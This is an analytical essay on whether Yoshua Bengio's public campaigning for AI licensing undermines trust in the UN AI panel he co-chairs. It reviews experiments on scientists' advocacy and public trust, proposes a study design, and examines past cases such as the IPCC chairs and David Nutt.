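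Bengio's work at LawZero resembles this approach more than his speech to the Security Council does. If LawZero can show that safer systems are also useful, companies will have less reason to resist rules that require them. But Dotson concedes that this approach usually brings gradual change. That suits pollution that a state can reduce year by year, but someone who fears an irreversible loss of control within a few years would reasonably think it too slow.

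### Disclosure and disagreement

On this view, asking Bengio to stop campaigning would hide his values without removing them from his work. Knowing his values and having him work with people who don't share them would be more useful. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make. A chair who did this would say how much worse he thinks a missed danger is than a false alarm, as well as declaring his funding and his support for licences.

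Bengio accepts much of this. In New Delhi he said that everyone is biased, himself included, and that a report therefore needs a group who can catch one another's mistakes. But the members have to disagree about the assumptions behind their judgements. Forty experts from different countries may all think that missing a danger is far worse than raising a false alarm, and then nobody will challenge the judgements that depend on that view. Readers also need to see the disagreements. In the UN report, the members affirm a "broad consensus" and say that no member has to endorse every point, but they do not say who disagreed or about what. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not shown how it secures its independence.

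None of this proves that a chair should campaign, since he can disclose his values without campaigning. Under Douglas's distinction, Bengio's fear of catastrophe can justify demanding strong evidence that a model is safe, but his wish for licences can't count as evidence that it is dangerous. Campaigning could make it harder to maintain that distinction, because a chair who has told the Security Council that the dangers are imminent may find it awkward to sign a report that says they are not.

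Both of the UN panel's co-chairs favour international limits on AI. If no assessment is neutral, replacing one of them with an equally qualified scientist who worries more about needless regulation would probably do more to balance the panel than asking Bengio to cancel his speeches.

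## Whether advocacy costs scientists public trust: surveys and experiments

Cancelling speeches would protect a panel's reputation only if advocacy lowers public trust in scientists, as people who want chairs to stay out of campaigns often assume. Researchers have tested this assumption several times since 2014, mostly with fictional scientists. Readers' average trust was usually about the same whether a scientist recommended a policy or only reported facts. But a few recommendations lowered trust, and a scientific journal's endorsement of a presidential candidate lowered it sharply among the other candidate's supporters.

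### What people say they want

In surveys, most people say they want scientists to take part in policy. Cologna, Knutti and colleagues polled the public in Germany and the United States, as well as climate researchers, for *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (2021). About 74% of the Americans and 70% of the Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies, according to *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026).

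Respondents thought a hypothetical scientist who advocated was less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and more likely to act in society's interest. Cologna, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues concluded that scientists' fears of losing credibility "may be misplaced". That should reassure most scientists, but governments need the chair of an assessment to be objective as well as honest, and an official who thought Bengio sincere could still wonder whether he had weighed the evidence evenly.

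Cologna and colleagues found similar attitudes in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), a survey of 71,922 people. In most countries, most people trusted scientists and thought scientists should be more involved in society and policymaking. The researchers added that distrust among even a small minority might affect how policymakers use evidence.

The survey is less useful for comparing one country with another. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed answers from 69,534 people to see whether the questions worked the same way in every country. They could make only two of the trust scale's four parts, benevolence and openness, comparable across countries. When they ranked the 68 countries on these two parts, 62 changed position, typically by about three places. The overall order stayed broadly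 the same, but small differences between countries probably mean little.

Answers also depend on the question. *An anchor in troubled times* compared German surveys from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. In September 2019, 56% of Germans thought political decisions about climate change should be based on science. In April 2020, 81% thought so about decisions on the pandemic. But agreement that "It is not up to scientists to get involved in politics" also rose. Some people seem to want politicians to listen to scientists but don't want scientists to take part in politics themselves.

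People who tell pollsters that scientists should advocate may also be imagining scientists who agree with them. Researchers have to show people a recommendation they dislike to find out how they react to it.

### The fictional Dr Wilson

John Kotcher had seen scientists worry about advocacy while he was a communications officer at the US National Academy of Sciences, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. In the summer of 2014, he and his colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment to find out whether they were right to worry, and published it in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*

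One of those colleagues described the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Each participant read a biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about climate change. In one of the post's six versions, Wilson only reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had reached 400 parts per million. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for unspecified action, argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations, or argued for building more nuclear power stations. IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public* gives the number of participants as 1,235 and adds that some read that Wilson was a climate scientist and others that he was a television station's chief meteorologist.

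Participants found Wilson about equally credible in every version except the one about nuclear power, where his credibility fell slightly. Their opinion of scientists in general did not noticeably change. Kotcher and colleagues suggested that some people thought Wilson had made a mistake because they wrongly believed nuclear power was a major cause of climate change. If so, they were judging his competence rather than punishing him for advocating. Others may have disliked nuclear power.

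Participants rated all six posts as more scientific than political, so the experiment did not test how people react to openly partisan scientists. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than liberals did, whether or not he advocated anything. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reported that Simon Donner, who had proposed the continuum from science to advocacy, welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

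Some of the same researchers then varied both the subject and the policy. In *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), 2,453 American adults each read an extract from a newspaper opinion piece by a Dr Wilson. A third of the versions contained only facts about a danger. In the rest, Wilson also recommended either a widely acceptable policy or a more contested one. Readers rated his credibility on a scale from 1 to 8.

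The table compares readers who saw a recommendation with readers who saw only the facts. Its figures come from Beall, Myers and colleagues' *Correction* (2019), which fixed errors in the original data without changing the main conclusions.

| Danger | Widely acceptable policy | Change in credibility | More contested policy | Change in credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand-washing | +0.22 | Compulsory yearly flu shots | −0.38 |
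| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medicinal use | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | Public alerts | +0.28 | Limits on coastal development | +0.26 |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.30 | Regulation to limit the danger | −0.01 |

Only four of these changes were statistically significant: the loss over flu shots, the gain from solar rebates and both gains over severe weather. They were also small. The loss over flu shots was about 0.27 standard deviations, where one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings varied, was 1.42 points. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

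Beall and colleagues suggest that Wilson lost credibility for advocating compulsory flu shots because they would affect everyone's body, whereas few people own land on the coast. A licence for frontier AI would bind a handful of companies, so on this reasoning it might resemble the limits on coastal development. A ban that took useful products away from the public might provoke more anger.

Compared with readers who saw only facts, those who read Wilson's case for compulsory flu shots thought he cared less about informing and serving the public and was more influenced by his political views. On all four subjects, readers noticed that he was trying to persuade them when he recommended a policy, but they didn't seem to mind. For flu and climate change, the more they thought he wanted to persuade people, the more credible they found him. They found him less credible if they thought he wanted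 to promote himself. The researchers could not assign readers' opinions of his motives at random, so readers who already trusted Wilson may have assumed his motives were good.

### Garden tiles in the Netherlands

In January 2025, Van Sebille and colleagues tested two of Pielke's roles directly. They took a text about the climate effects of gardens from a Dutch website where scientists answer the public's questions, and attributed it to a fictional professor of ecology. In the science arbiter's version, he explained how plants cool a city better than paving does. In the issue advocate's version, he also told readers to "get rid of those garden tiles" and said he thought the government should do more to encourage green gardens.

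The 996 people in the analysis rated the professor on the nine traits that Kotcher's team had used, which covered competence, integrity and goodwill. His average score was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in every group. It was slightly higher when he advocated, mainly because readers thought he was more sensitive and cared more about society.

The advocate also mentioned that he had taken the tiles out of his own garden, so readers may have liked his story rather than his opinion. Both versions had the headline "Removing all tiles from Dutch gardens is good for climate", so even the arbiter seemed to favour one side. Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, but the advocate's version still divided readers slightly more than the arbiter's. Those who worried about climate change tended to rate the advocate higher than the arbiter, and those who worried least tended to rate him lower.

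People with gardens felt no more called to make them greener after reading the advocate's version, apart from a small difference among some whose gardens were already mostly green.

### Claiming that science settles the question

Wilson and the Dutch professor either recommended something or did not, but *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (Post and Bienzeisler, 2024) compared two ways of recommending the same thing. Its epistocrat claims that research proves a policy right and leaves society nothing to debate. Its honest broker draws the same conclusion but admits that it rests on one scientist's view of a larger problem.

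They ran the experiment with almost 2,000 people for each of three German disputes: closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights to protect the climate, and shooting wolves that come into residential areas. In the schools case, a fictional child psychiatrist reported that lockdowns were harming young people. In the epistocrat version, he told politicians to "listen to the science" and keep schools open. In the honest broker version, he saw good reasons to keep them open, but pointed out that people were still getting infected and called for an open discussion of how to weigh the two harms. Other participants read about an epidemiologist who wanted schools closed.

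In the disputes over flights and wolves, participants trusted the honest broker about 0.4 points more than the epistocrat on a seven-point scale, whichever side he took. The difference came mostly from people who opposed his advice. Those whose views were one standard deviation further from his than average trusted him between 0.51 and 0.76 standard deviations more than the epistocrat. They also trusted his evidence more, although it was identical in both versions.

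In the dispute over schools, by contrast, the honest broker gained only about 0.26 standard deviations in trust among opponents of opening schools, and lost 0.21 among supporters. When the scientist argued for closing schools, opponents of opening them trusted his evidence more but did not trust him more. Post and Bienzeisler suggest that people had already heard so much about schools that one article could hardly change their minds.

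In Pielke's terms, the experiment's "honest broker" was a mild issue advocate, since he argued for one policy, and its "epistocrat" was closer to a stealth advocate. The experiment therefore supports open advocacy over stealth advocacy. It can't show whether either scientist would have earned more trust by giving no advice, because Post and Bienzeisler did not include a version without advice.

Bengio's speech to the Security Council had elements of both styles. He admitted uncertainty, but some ambassadors may have heard his list of demands as an attempt to end the discussion.

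### *Nature* endorses a candidate

The largest loss of trust followed the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for US president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment from the summer of 2021. Half of an American sample read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang analysed the answers of 3,885 people who supported either Biden or Donald Trump.

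The endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* by 0.85 standard deviations on whether the journal was well informed and by 0.63 on whether it was unbiased. Among Biden supporters, trust that the journal was well informed rose by only 0.11 standard deviations, and trust that it was unbiased did not rise.

Zhang also measured behavior by offering everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so this information might have affected their health. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the redesign asked for the articles from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement.

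Trump supporters also lost some trust in US scientists in general, rating them 0.13 standard deviations lower for being informed and 0.16 lower for being unbiased. Trust in *Nature* fell much more, but most US scientists had no part in the endorsement. The result gives some support to Lackey's fear that scientists who campaign harm colleagues who do not. But *Nature* is famous enough to represent science as a whole, and Kotcher and colleagues found no such effect when the advocate was one unknown man.

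Zhang found no clear sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of which candidate had handled the pandemic better or made better use of science.

Surprise seems to have made the loss of trust worse. Before showing either message, Zhang asked people how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure of it. An official who has known for years that Bengio favours licensing may therefore react little to another speech, though she may have lost some trust in him when she first found out.

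### Why the results differ

Kotcher's and Zhang's results look contradictory. Zhang reconciles them with Donner's continuum, arguing that a scientist who tells people how to vote is closer to the advocacy end than one who argues for a policy. That may be right, but his experiment differed from Kotcher's in other ways. *Nature* is an institution, it endorsed a party's candidate, and it criticised the man many participants had voted for. The party label alone could explain the loss of trust.

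Whether people agree with a recommendation probably matters more than how specific it is. Wilson lost no credibility by supporting two specific policies, cutting emissions from coal plants and limiting coastal development, but he did lose credibility over nuclear power and compulsory flu shots, which many Americans dislike. In the German experiment, each one-point difference in people's policy preferences on a seven-point scale was associated with a difference of 0.22 to 0.50 points in their trust in the scientist.

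An average can hide this. In Zhang's analysis, about 60% of the people supported Biden and 40% supported Trump. The average change in trust that *Nature* was well informed was therefore

0.60 × 0.11 + 0.40 × (−0.85) ≈ −0.27

standard deviations. Someone who saw only the average would call the loss small and miss a large one among two-fifths of the audience. Beall and colleagues did check whether political ideology explained their results, and it mostly did not. But ideology is a rough guide to what someone thinks about a particular policy. For the UN panel, whose findings are meant for governments that disagree about AI, losing the trust of one side would be serious even if the average hardly moved.

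People who dislike a remedy may also start to doubt the problem. Post and Bienzeisler cite an experiment by Campbell and Kay, who found that Republicans were more sceptical about climate change when they associated it with government regulation than with free-market policies. This resembles the process Pielke described, in which a disagreement about policy becomes a fight about science. An official who dislikes licensing might likewise become more sceptical of the panel's evidence on AI agents after hearing its co-chair use similar evidence to argue for licences. But distrust of a source does not always make people doubt the problem. Trump supporters who read about *Nature*'s endorsement were not measurably less likely to believe in human-caused climate change.

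Trust can also depend on what an audience expects of a scientist. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rabinovich, Morton and Birney led some people to believe that climate scientists mostly want to inform the public, and others that they mostly want to persuade it. A persuasive message lowered trust among the first group and raised it among the second. The chair of a neutral assessment has in effect promised to inform. The experiment did not test assessment chairs, but if the same pattern holds for them, a chair would lose more trust by campaigning than a scientist without an official post, and would lose less if he made clear beforehand that he also campaigns.

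All of these experiments measured people's reactions soon after they read a single message, whereas Bengio has argued for licensing since 2023 in interviews, essays and speeches. Repeated advocacy might gradually erode trust, or people might get used to it. Van Sebille and colleagues suggest that trust could grow if many climate scientists advocated for years. Real campaigners also face public opposition, such as the White House adviser Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, but the people who read Dr Wilson's opinion piece did not then hear anyone reject his proposal.

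### Public opinion of AI scientists

AI scientists start with less trust than climate scientists, the subject of most of this research. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel of American adults to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Each survey had between 1,500 and 1,750 respondents, who scored 13 statements from 1 to 5. Higher scores in the table are more favourable.

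| | AI scientists (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) | Scientists in general (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all statements | 0.28 | 1.32 | 0.85 |

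Americans saw AI scientists as nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy, and worried most about the unintended consequences of their work. Opinions hardly changed between February 2024 and February 2025, so Walter and colleagues doubt the distrust is just a passing reaction to a new technology.

Political ideology explained about 31% of the variation in opinions of climate scientists but only 2% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists in 2025. When an AI scientist recommends a law, Americans may therefore be less likely to see it as support for one party, and a backlash like the one Zhang found may also be less likely. That could change if the parties take opposite sides on AI, as they did on climate change.

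Low trust in AI scientists could help or hurt one who campaigns for limits. It might help Bengio if respondents were thinking of people who build AI for companies, because he criticises those companies. His warnings also match the public's main worry. Beall and colleagues cite research showing that people trust speakers more when they seem to be acting against their own interests, and Bengio is warning about a field he helped to create. But people who think all AI scientists are biased may not care which side a scientist is on.

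Walter and colleagues did not ask about advocacy, and there appears to be no published experiment on AI scientists who advocate. Anyone who applies the results for Dr Wilson to Bengio assumes that people react to AI licences much as they do to coal plants or coastal development.

### An experiment on chairs who campaign

None of these studies tested a scientist who also chairs an official assessment, and none measured the trust of ministers or diplomats. Most measured trust in the scientist, whereas a government needs to know whether it can trust the report. Messling and colleagues point out that advocacy might also make other scientists doubt a researcher's ability to produce objective work, an effect that the experiments on the public cannot detect.

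A better experiment would use a fictional international panel on AI. Every participant would read the same finding, that tests before release can miss dangerous abilities. Half would learn that a Dr Martin co-chairs the panel, and half that she is an ordinary member. In each half, some would read an interview in which she only explains the finding, and others would read one in which she also calls for licences. All participants would then say how much they trusted the panel's report.

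The important result would be the extra cost of campaigning as chair. If *C* is average trust in the report when Dr Martin is co-chair and *M* is average trust when she is an ordinary member, the extra cost is the difference between two changes:

*D* = (*C* when she campaigns − *C* when she explains) − (*M* when she campaigns − *M* when she explains)

Suppose trust in the report falls from 5.4 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale when a co-chair campaigns, and from 5.4 to 5.3 when an ordinary member does. Then *D*, the difference between the two changes, is −0.4 − (−0.1), or −0.3. Campaigning lowers trust in both cases, but three-quarters of the drop for the co-chair is due to her position.

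The experiment would have to be large, because *D* depends on four averages and each has its own error. With *n* people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of *σ*, the standard error of *D* is 2*σ*/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need it to be about 2.8 times the standard error. That gives

*n* = (5.6*σ*/*D*)²

To detect an extra loss of trust of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need 784 people in each of four groups, or 3,136 in all. If only a third of the public opposed licences, measuring the effect among opponents would require about 9,400 people.

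Researchers should ask readers for their opinions about AI regulation before showing them anything, as Post and Bienzeisler did for the disputes they studied. They should also add versions in which Dr Martin argues that licences are unnecessary. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether readers objected to a chair who campaigns or only to one who disagrees with them.

Another version would test the simplest remedy, a disclaimer. Dr Martin would call for licences but add that she is speaking for herself and that the panel makes no recommendations. If trust in the report recovered, a chair could campaign openly with little loss of trust, and if it did not, the case for asking chairs to stay silent would be stronger. The researchers could also have her state her preference once, in the report's preface, and never campaign for it, to separate the effect of holding an opinion from the effect of promoting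 it.

People may say they distrust a source and still use it, so asking about trust is not enough. Following Zhang, the researchers could offer participants a choice between the panel's summary and one from another source. They could also ask about the panel's other members, since Dr Martin's speeches might reduce trust in them too. Some participants should read several interviews over a few months, along with replies from her opponents, and answer again later. In an experiment across several countries, the researchers should compare the change in trust within each one, because Yang and Ma's results make it risky to compare levels of trust between countries.

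Officials would be much harder to study. If 400 civil servants who advise ministers on technology agreed to take part, each of the four groups would have 100 people, and the researchers could reliably detect an extra loss of trust only if it were about 0.56 standard deviations or larger. They could detect smaller differences by asking each official to judge several fictional panels with different chairs. Even then, an official who says in a survey that a chair's speeches do not bother her may act differently when a rival government quotes those speeches in a negotiation.

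## How governments have treated panels whose leaders took sides

Nobody has run such an experiment on officials, but governments have dealt with outspoken chairs for more than twenty years, and their reactions provide a rougher test. If a leader's campaigning makes governments discount an assessment, we would expect officials to complain about it and relations to improve when someone quieter takes over.

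Governments may also turn against a panel because they dislike its findings or think that no international body should have a say in the subject. An official who dislikes a finding may find it easier to attack the person who announced it, so the stated reason isn't always the real one. Checking when the objections began can help, because a government that objected before the leader took sides was objecting to something else.

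### Robert Watson loses his post

Robert Watson, a British-born atmospheric chemist, chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002. He had worked on environmental policy in Bill Clinton's White House, and as chair he spoke bluntly about the dangers of warming and the need to cut emissions. In January 2001, the month George W. Bush became president, the IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years.

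On 6 February, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil faxed the White House a memo that included the question "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" The memo described Watson as the choice of Al Gore, Clinton's vice-president, and proposed keeping Clinton-era officials out of decisions at the IPCC. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and published it in April 2002. By then the US government was backing Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, for IPCC chair. Later that month, governments gave Pachauri 76 votes, Watson 49 and a Brazilian candidate 7.

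The memo proves that an oil company's lobbyist raised the idea, but not that the administration acted on it. The United States also had only one vote. Many developing countries had their own reason to prefer Pachauri, since both previous chairs had come from rich countries.

Changing the chair did little to change American policy. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, a year before Watson left, and did not reconsider. Gore dismissed Pachauri as the "let's drag our feet" candidate, but under Pachauri the IPCC called the warming of the climate "unequivocal" in its 2007 report. The administration seems to have objected more to the findings and the treaty than to Watson's manner. Other governments evidently did not hold his outspokenness against him for long, because in 2016 they elected him to chair the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity.

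### Rajendra Pachauri and the Himalayan glaciers

Pachauri turned out to be more of a campaigner than Watson. In January 2008 he asked people to eat less meat, and said that the IPCC had previously been afraid to say so. This presented a personal recommendation as the panel's. He was more careful in August 2009, when a reporter asked whether he supported limiting atmospheric carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million. He replied that he could take no position as chairman, but fully supported the goal "as a human being".

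Governments had seen some of this before they re-elected him, unopposed, in September 2008. His serious trouble began with a mistake in the IPCC's 2007 report, which said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciologists considered this physically implausible. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but their comments were not dealt with properly.

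In November 2009, India's environment ministry published a paper that disputed claims of rapid glacier loss in the Himalayas. Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, called it "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC admitted that the 2035 date it had given for the glaciers' disappearance was wrong.

Meanwhile, journalists were asking about Pachauri's outside work. He ran a research institute in Delhi and advised companies including Deutsche Bank and Toyota. The accountants KPMG found no sign that he had profited personally, since the companies had paid the institute. The Sunday Telegraph, which had published allegations about his finances, later apologised.

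Jairam Ramesh, India's environment minister, came close to saying that advocacy had damaged his trust in the IPCC. In February 2010 he said, "There is a fine line between climate science and climate evangelism," and added that he was for climate science. He announced that India could not depend only on the IPCC and would have its own network of scientists assess the effects of warming. The government did partly discount the panel, but Ramesh's examples were errors by the panel rather than advocacy, and Pachauri had just insulted a paper from Ramesh's ministry. India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, publicly supported Pachauri and the IPCC the same week.

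Opponents in the US House went further and won a vote in February 2011, by 244 to 179, to stop funding the IPCC, but the Senate did not agree. The sponsor complained of waste and dubious science, which is mainly an objection to the panel's findings. Governments as a whole kept using its work. At Cancún in December 2010, less than a year after the IPCC admitted the mistake, they cited its 2007 report as the basis for deep cuts in emissions.

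### The InterAcademy Council's review

In March 2010, Pachauri and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the committee, which reported in August.

The committee judged the IPCC successful overall but wanted reforms. It noted that critics had accused IPCC leaders of promoting specific climate policies, and warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". It advised leaders to keep their personal opinions out of public appearances about the reports. The committee had questionnaires and interviews, but it did not measure whether any government had trusted the IPCC less because of Pachauri's statements, so its warning is the considered opinion of experienced people.

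Most of the recommendations concerned other weaknesses. The committee wanted editors to make sure authors answered reviewers' comments, which might have caught the glacier mistake. It proposed a policy on conflicts of interest, an executive committee that included outsiders, and an executive director to run the panel day to day. It also recommended limiting the chair to one assessment, because it thought two terms, about twelve years, were too long in a fast-moving and contested field.

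Governments adopted much of this between October 2010 and June 2012, though they weakened some of it. They created the executive committee but did not put outsiders on it, and they kept the existing post of secretary instead of appointing an executive director. They limited future chairs to one term, with room for exceptions. Pachauri stayed until 2015, when he resigned after a colleague accused him of sexual harassment. Under a new communications strategy, people who spoke for the IPCC were to avoid statements that audiences could take as advocacy.

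Under the conflict-of-interest policy that the IPCC adopted in 2011, a person who sincerely holds a view and does not stand to gain from it has no conflict of interest. The IPCC treats strong opinions as a source of bias, which it tries to manage by choosing authors with different perspectives. By that standard, Bengio's support for licensing would not be a conflict of interest, but it would be a reason to appoint people who disagree with him.

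### The British drugs adviser who criticised ministers

The clearest case of a government objecting to a chair's advocacy is that of David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who chaired Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which recommends how severely the law should treat each drug. In a journal article in early 2009, he calculated that horse riding caused serious harm far more often per occasion than taking ecstasy. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, made him apologise. That October, a research centre published a lecture in which Nutt ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and accused Smith of distorting and devaluing scientific research.

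Her successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt the next day. Johnson told him that he could not let the public confuse scientific advice with policy. In a letter to The Guardian, Johnson wrote that Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy".

But ministers had been rejecting the council's advice before Nutt took over. In 2008, under his predecessor, the council recommended leaving cannabis in the lowest of three legal classes, and Smith moved it up anyway. In 2009 she also rejected its advice to downgrade ecstasy. Nutt's criticism was partly a response to these decisions, so although he lost the post over his campaigning, it cannot have caused the government to discount the evidence in these cases.

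Dismissing him also damaged the council. Five members resigned within two weeks, and other scientists protested that ministers were punishing an adviser for speaking honestly. In March 2010 the government published principles for its dealings with scientific advisers. Ministers were to respect advisers' academic freedom and explain why when they rejected advice. Advisers could speak to the press independently, but they had to make clear in what capacity they were speaking and accept that elected ministers consider other things besides science.

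Nutt's position differed from Bengio's. Nutt's council was supposed to recommend policy, so having a view on drug laws broke no rule of neutrality. He also attacked the ministers he advised, in public and by name. Bengio answers to many governments, and no single minister can dismiss him as Johnson dismissed Nutt.

### The United States and the Safety Report

The United States backed the first full edition of the Safety Report in January 2025 but not the second in February 2026. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce, named in the 2025 edition, gave no public explanation.

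The refusal had little practical effect because other governments still nominated advisers and, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Britain's AI Security Institute housed the secretariat. But the absence of the United States was conspicuous, because most of the companies whose models the report assesses are based there.

Without a stated reason, the best clue is what changed between the two editions. Bengio chaired both, and he had called for licensing before work on the first began. But the American government had changed. Joe Biden's officials took part while scientists prepared the first edition, which came out nine days after Donald Trump's inauguration. This suggests that the change of president mattered more than Bengio's opinions. His opinions may still have played a part, because he signed the superintelligence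 statement between the two editions. American officials may also have disliked the second edition's stronger evidence for several risks.

Trump's officials had shown impatience with people who warn about AI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Vance also suspected that companies asking for regulation wanted to crush their competitors. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, went further and blamed a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning the public against the technology, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

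Sacks's accusation seems to be the closest American officials have come to objecting to Bengio's advocacy, and an official who believed it would probably distrust Bengio. But Sacks accused a whole movement, and his complaint would apply equally to a scientist who had never led an assessment.

A general retreat from international bodies explains the refusal at least as well. In January 2026, a few weeks before the second edition appeared, the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization for reasons unrelated to Bengio.

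### The vote against the UN panel

On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote before the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's AI panel. Explaining the American vote, its delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said would decide economic and strategic competition.

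The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

The American motive is not entirely clear. The delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which could refer to its membership. The United States had not forced a vote when the Assembly set up the panel by consensus the previous August, and the list of members, which included Bengio, was new. But according to the UN's account of the meeting, the delegate did not name any of them.

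The dates suggest that Bengio's advocacy was not the main cause of US opposition to the panel. In July 2025, the administration complained in its AI Action Plan that international efforts favoured "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and were open to growing influence from the Chinese Communist Party, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts. In September, before the UN had chosen the panel's members, the White House adviser Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association. When the vote came, Bengio was not yet co-chair and the panel had published nothing, so the United States could not have been objecting to his conduct as co-chair or to the panel's findings.

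The American position hardly changed once the panel had leaders and a report. Eight days after the vote, Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. In September, at a Security Council meeting where Bengio also spoke, Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Xinhua reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the Council for common international standards, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic for systems to verify what advanced models can do. The American government turned down these requests from the heads of two leading American companies, so it did not need a scientist's campaigning as a reason for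 its position.

The United States still accepts some cooperation on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 joint statement in which the United States and 34 other nations supported a pro-growth approach. The United States also sent an official to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where she spoke about economic growth and adoption. In September it made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

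American officials had by then accepted some of the dangers that Bengio describes. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release. The same order ruled out compulsory licensing, which Bengio called for in his speech to the Security Council three months later. The administration could agree with much of what he said about the dangers while rejecting both licensing and the UN's involvement.

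### What other governments asked the panel to do

The best record of how other governments regard the panel is UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript. On 19 June, twelve days before the preliminary report came out, Bengio and Ressa met with diplomats in the General Assembly for more than two hours. Thirty-five countries and groups of countries spoke, not including the United States, and none mentioned Bengio's campaigning.

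India came closest to raising this worry. Its delegate said that risks should not become the panel's "sole focus", since AI could also improve farming, schools and health care in developing countries. He wanted the panel to keep strictly to its mandate and avoid "policy prescription". South Korea's delegate hoped that evidence rather than fear would drive governance. A co-chair who campaigns about catastrophe could easily strengthen such concerns, but both delegates were describing the report they wanted, and neither criticised the person leading it.

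Many developing countries wanted more advice from the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Brazil, Kenya and the Philippines also said they expected recommendations. Bengio had to explain that there would be none. Ressa then made his answer less clear. She said that making policy was the governments' job, but a moment later added, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies."

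These countries mostly wanted advice about money, computing power, training and technology transfer. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only kind of contributor to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Developing countries may therefore have more reason to fear that Bengio will spend the panel's time on the wrong subject than to object to his opinions on licensing. A co-chair who never campaigned could raise the same fear, because it is partly about the panel's scope.

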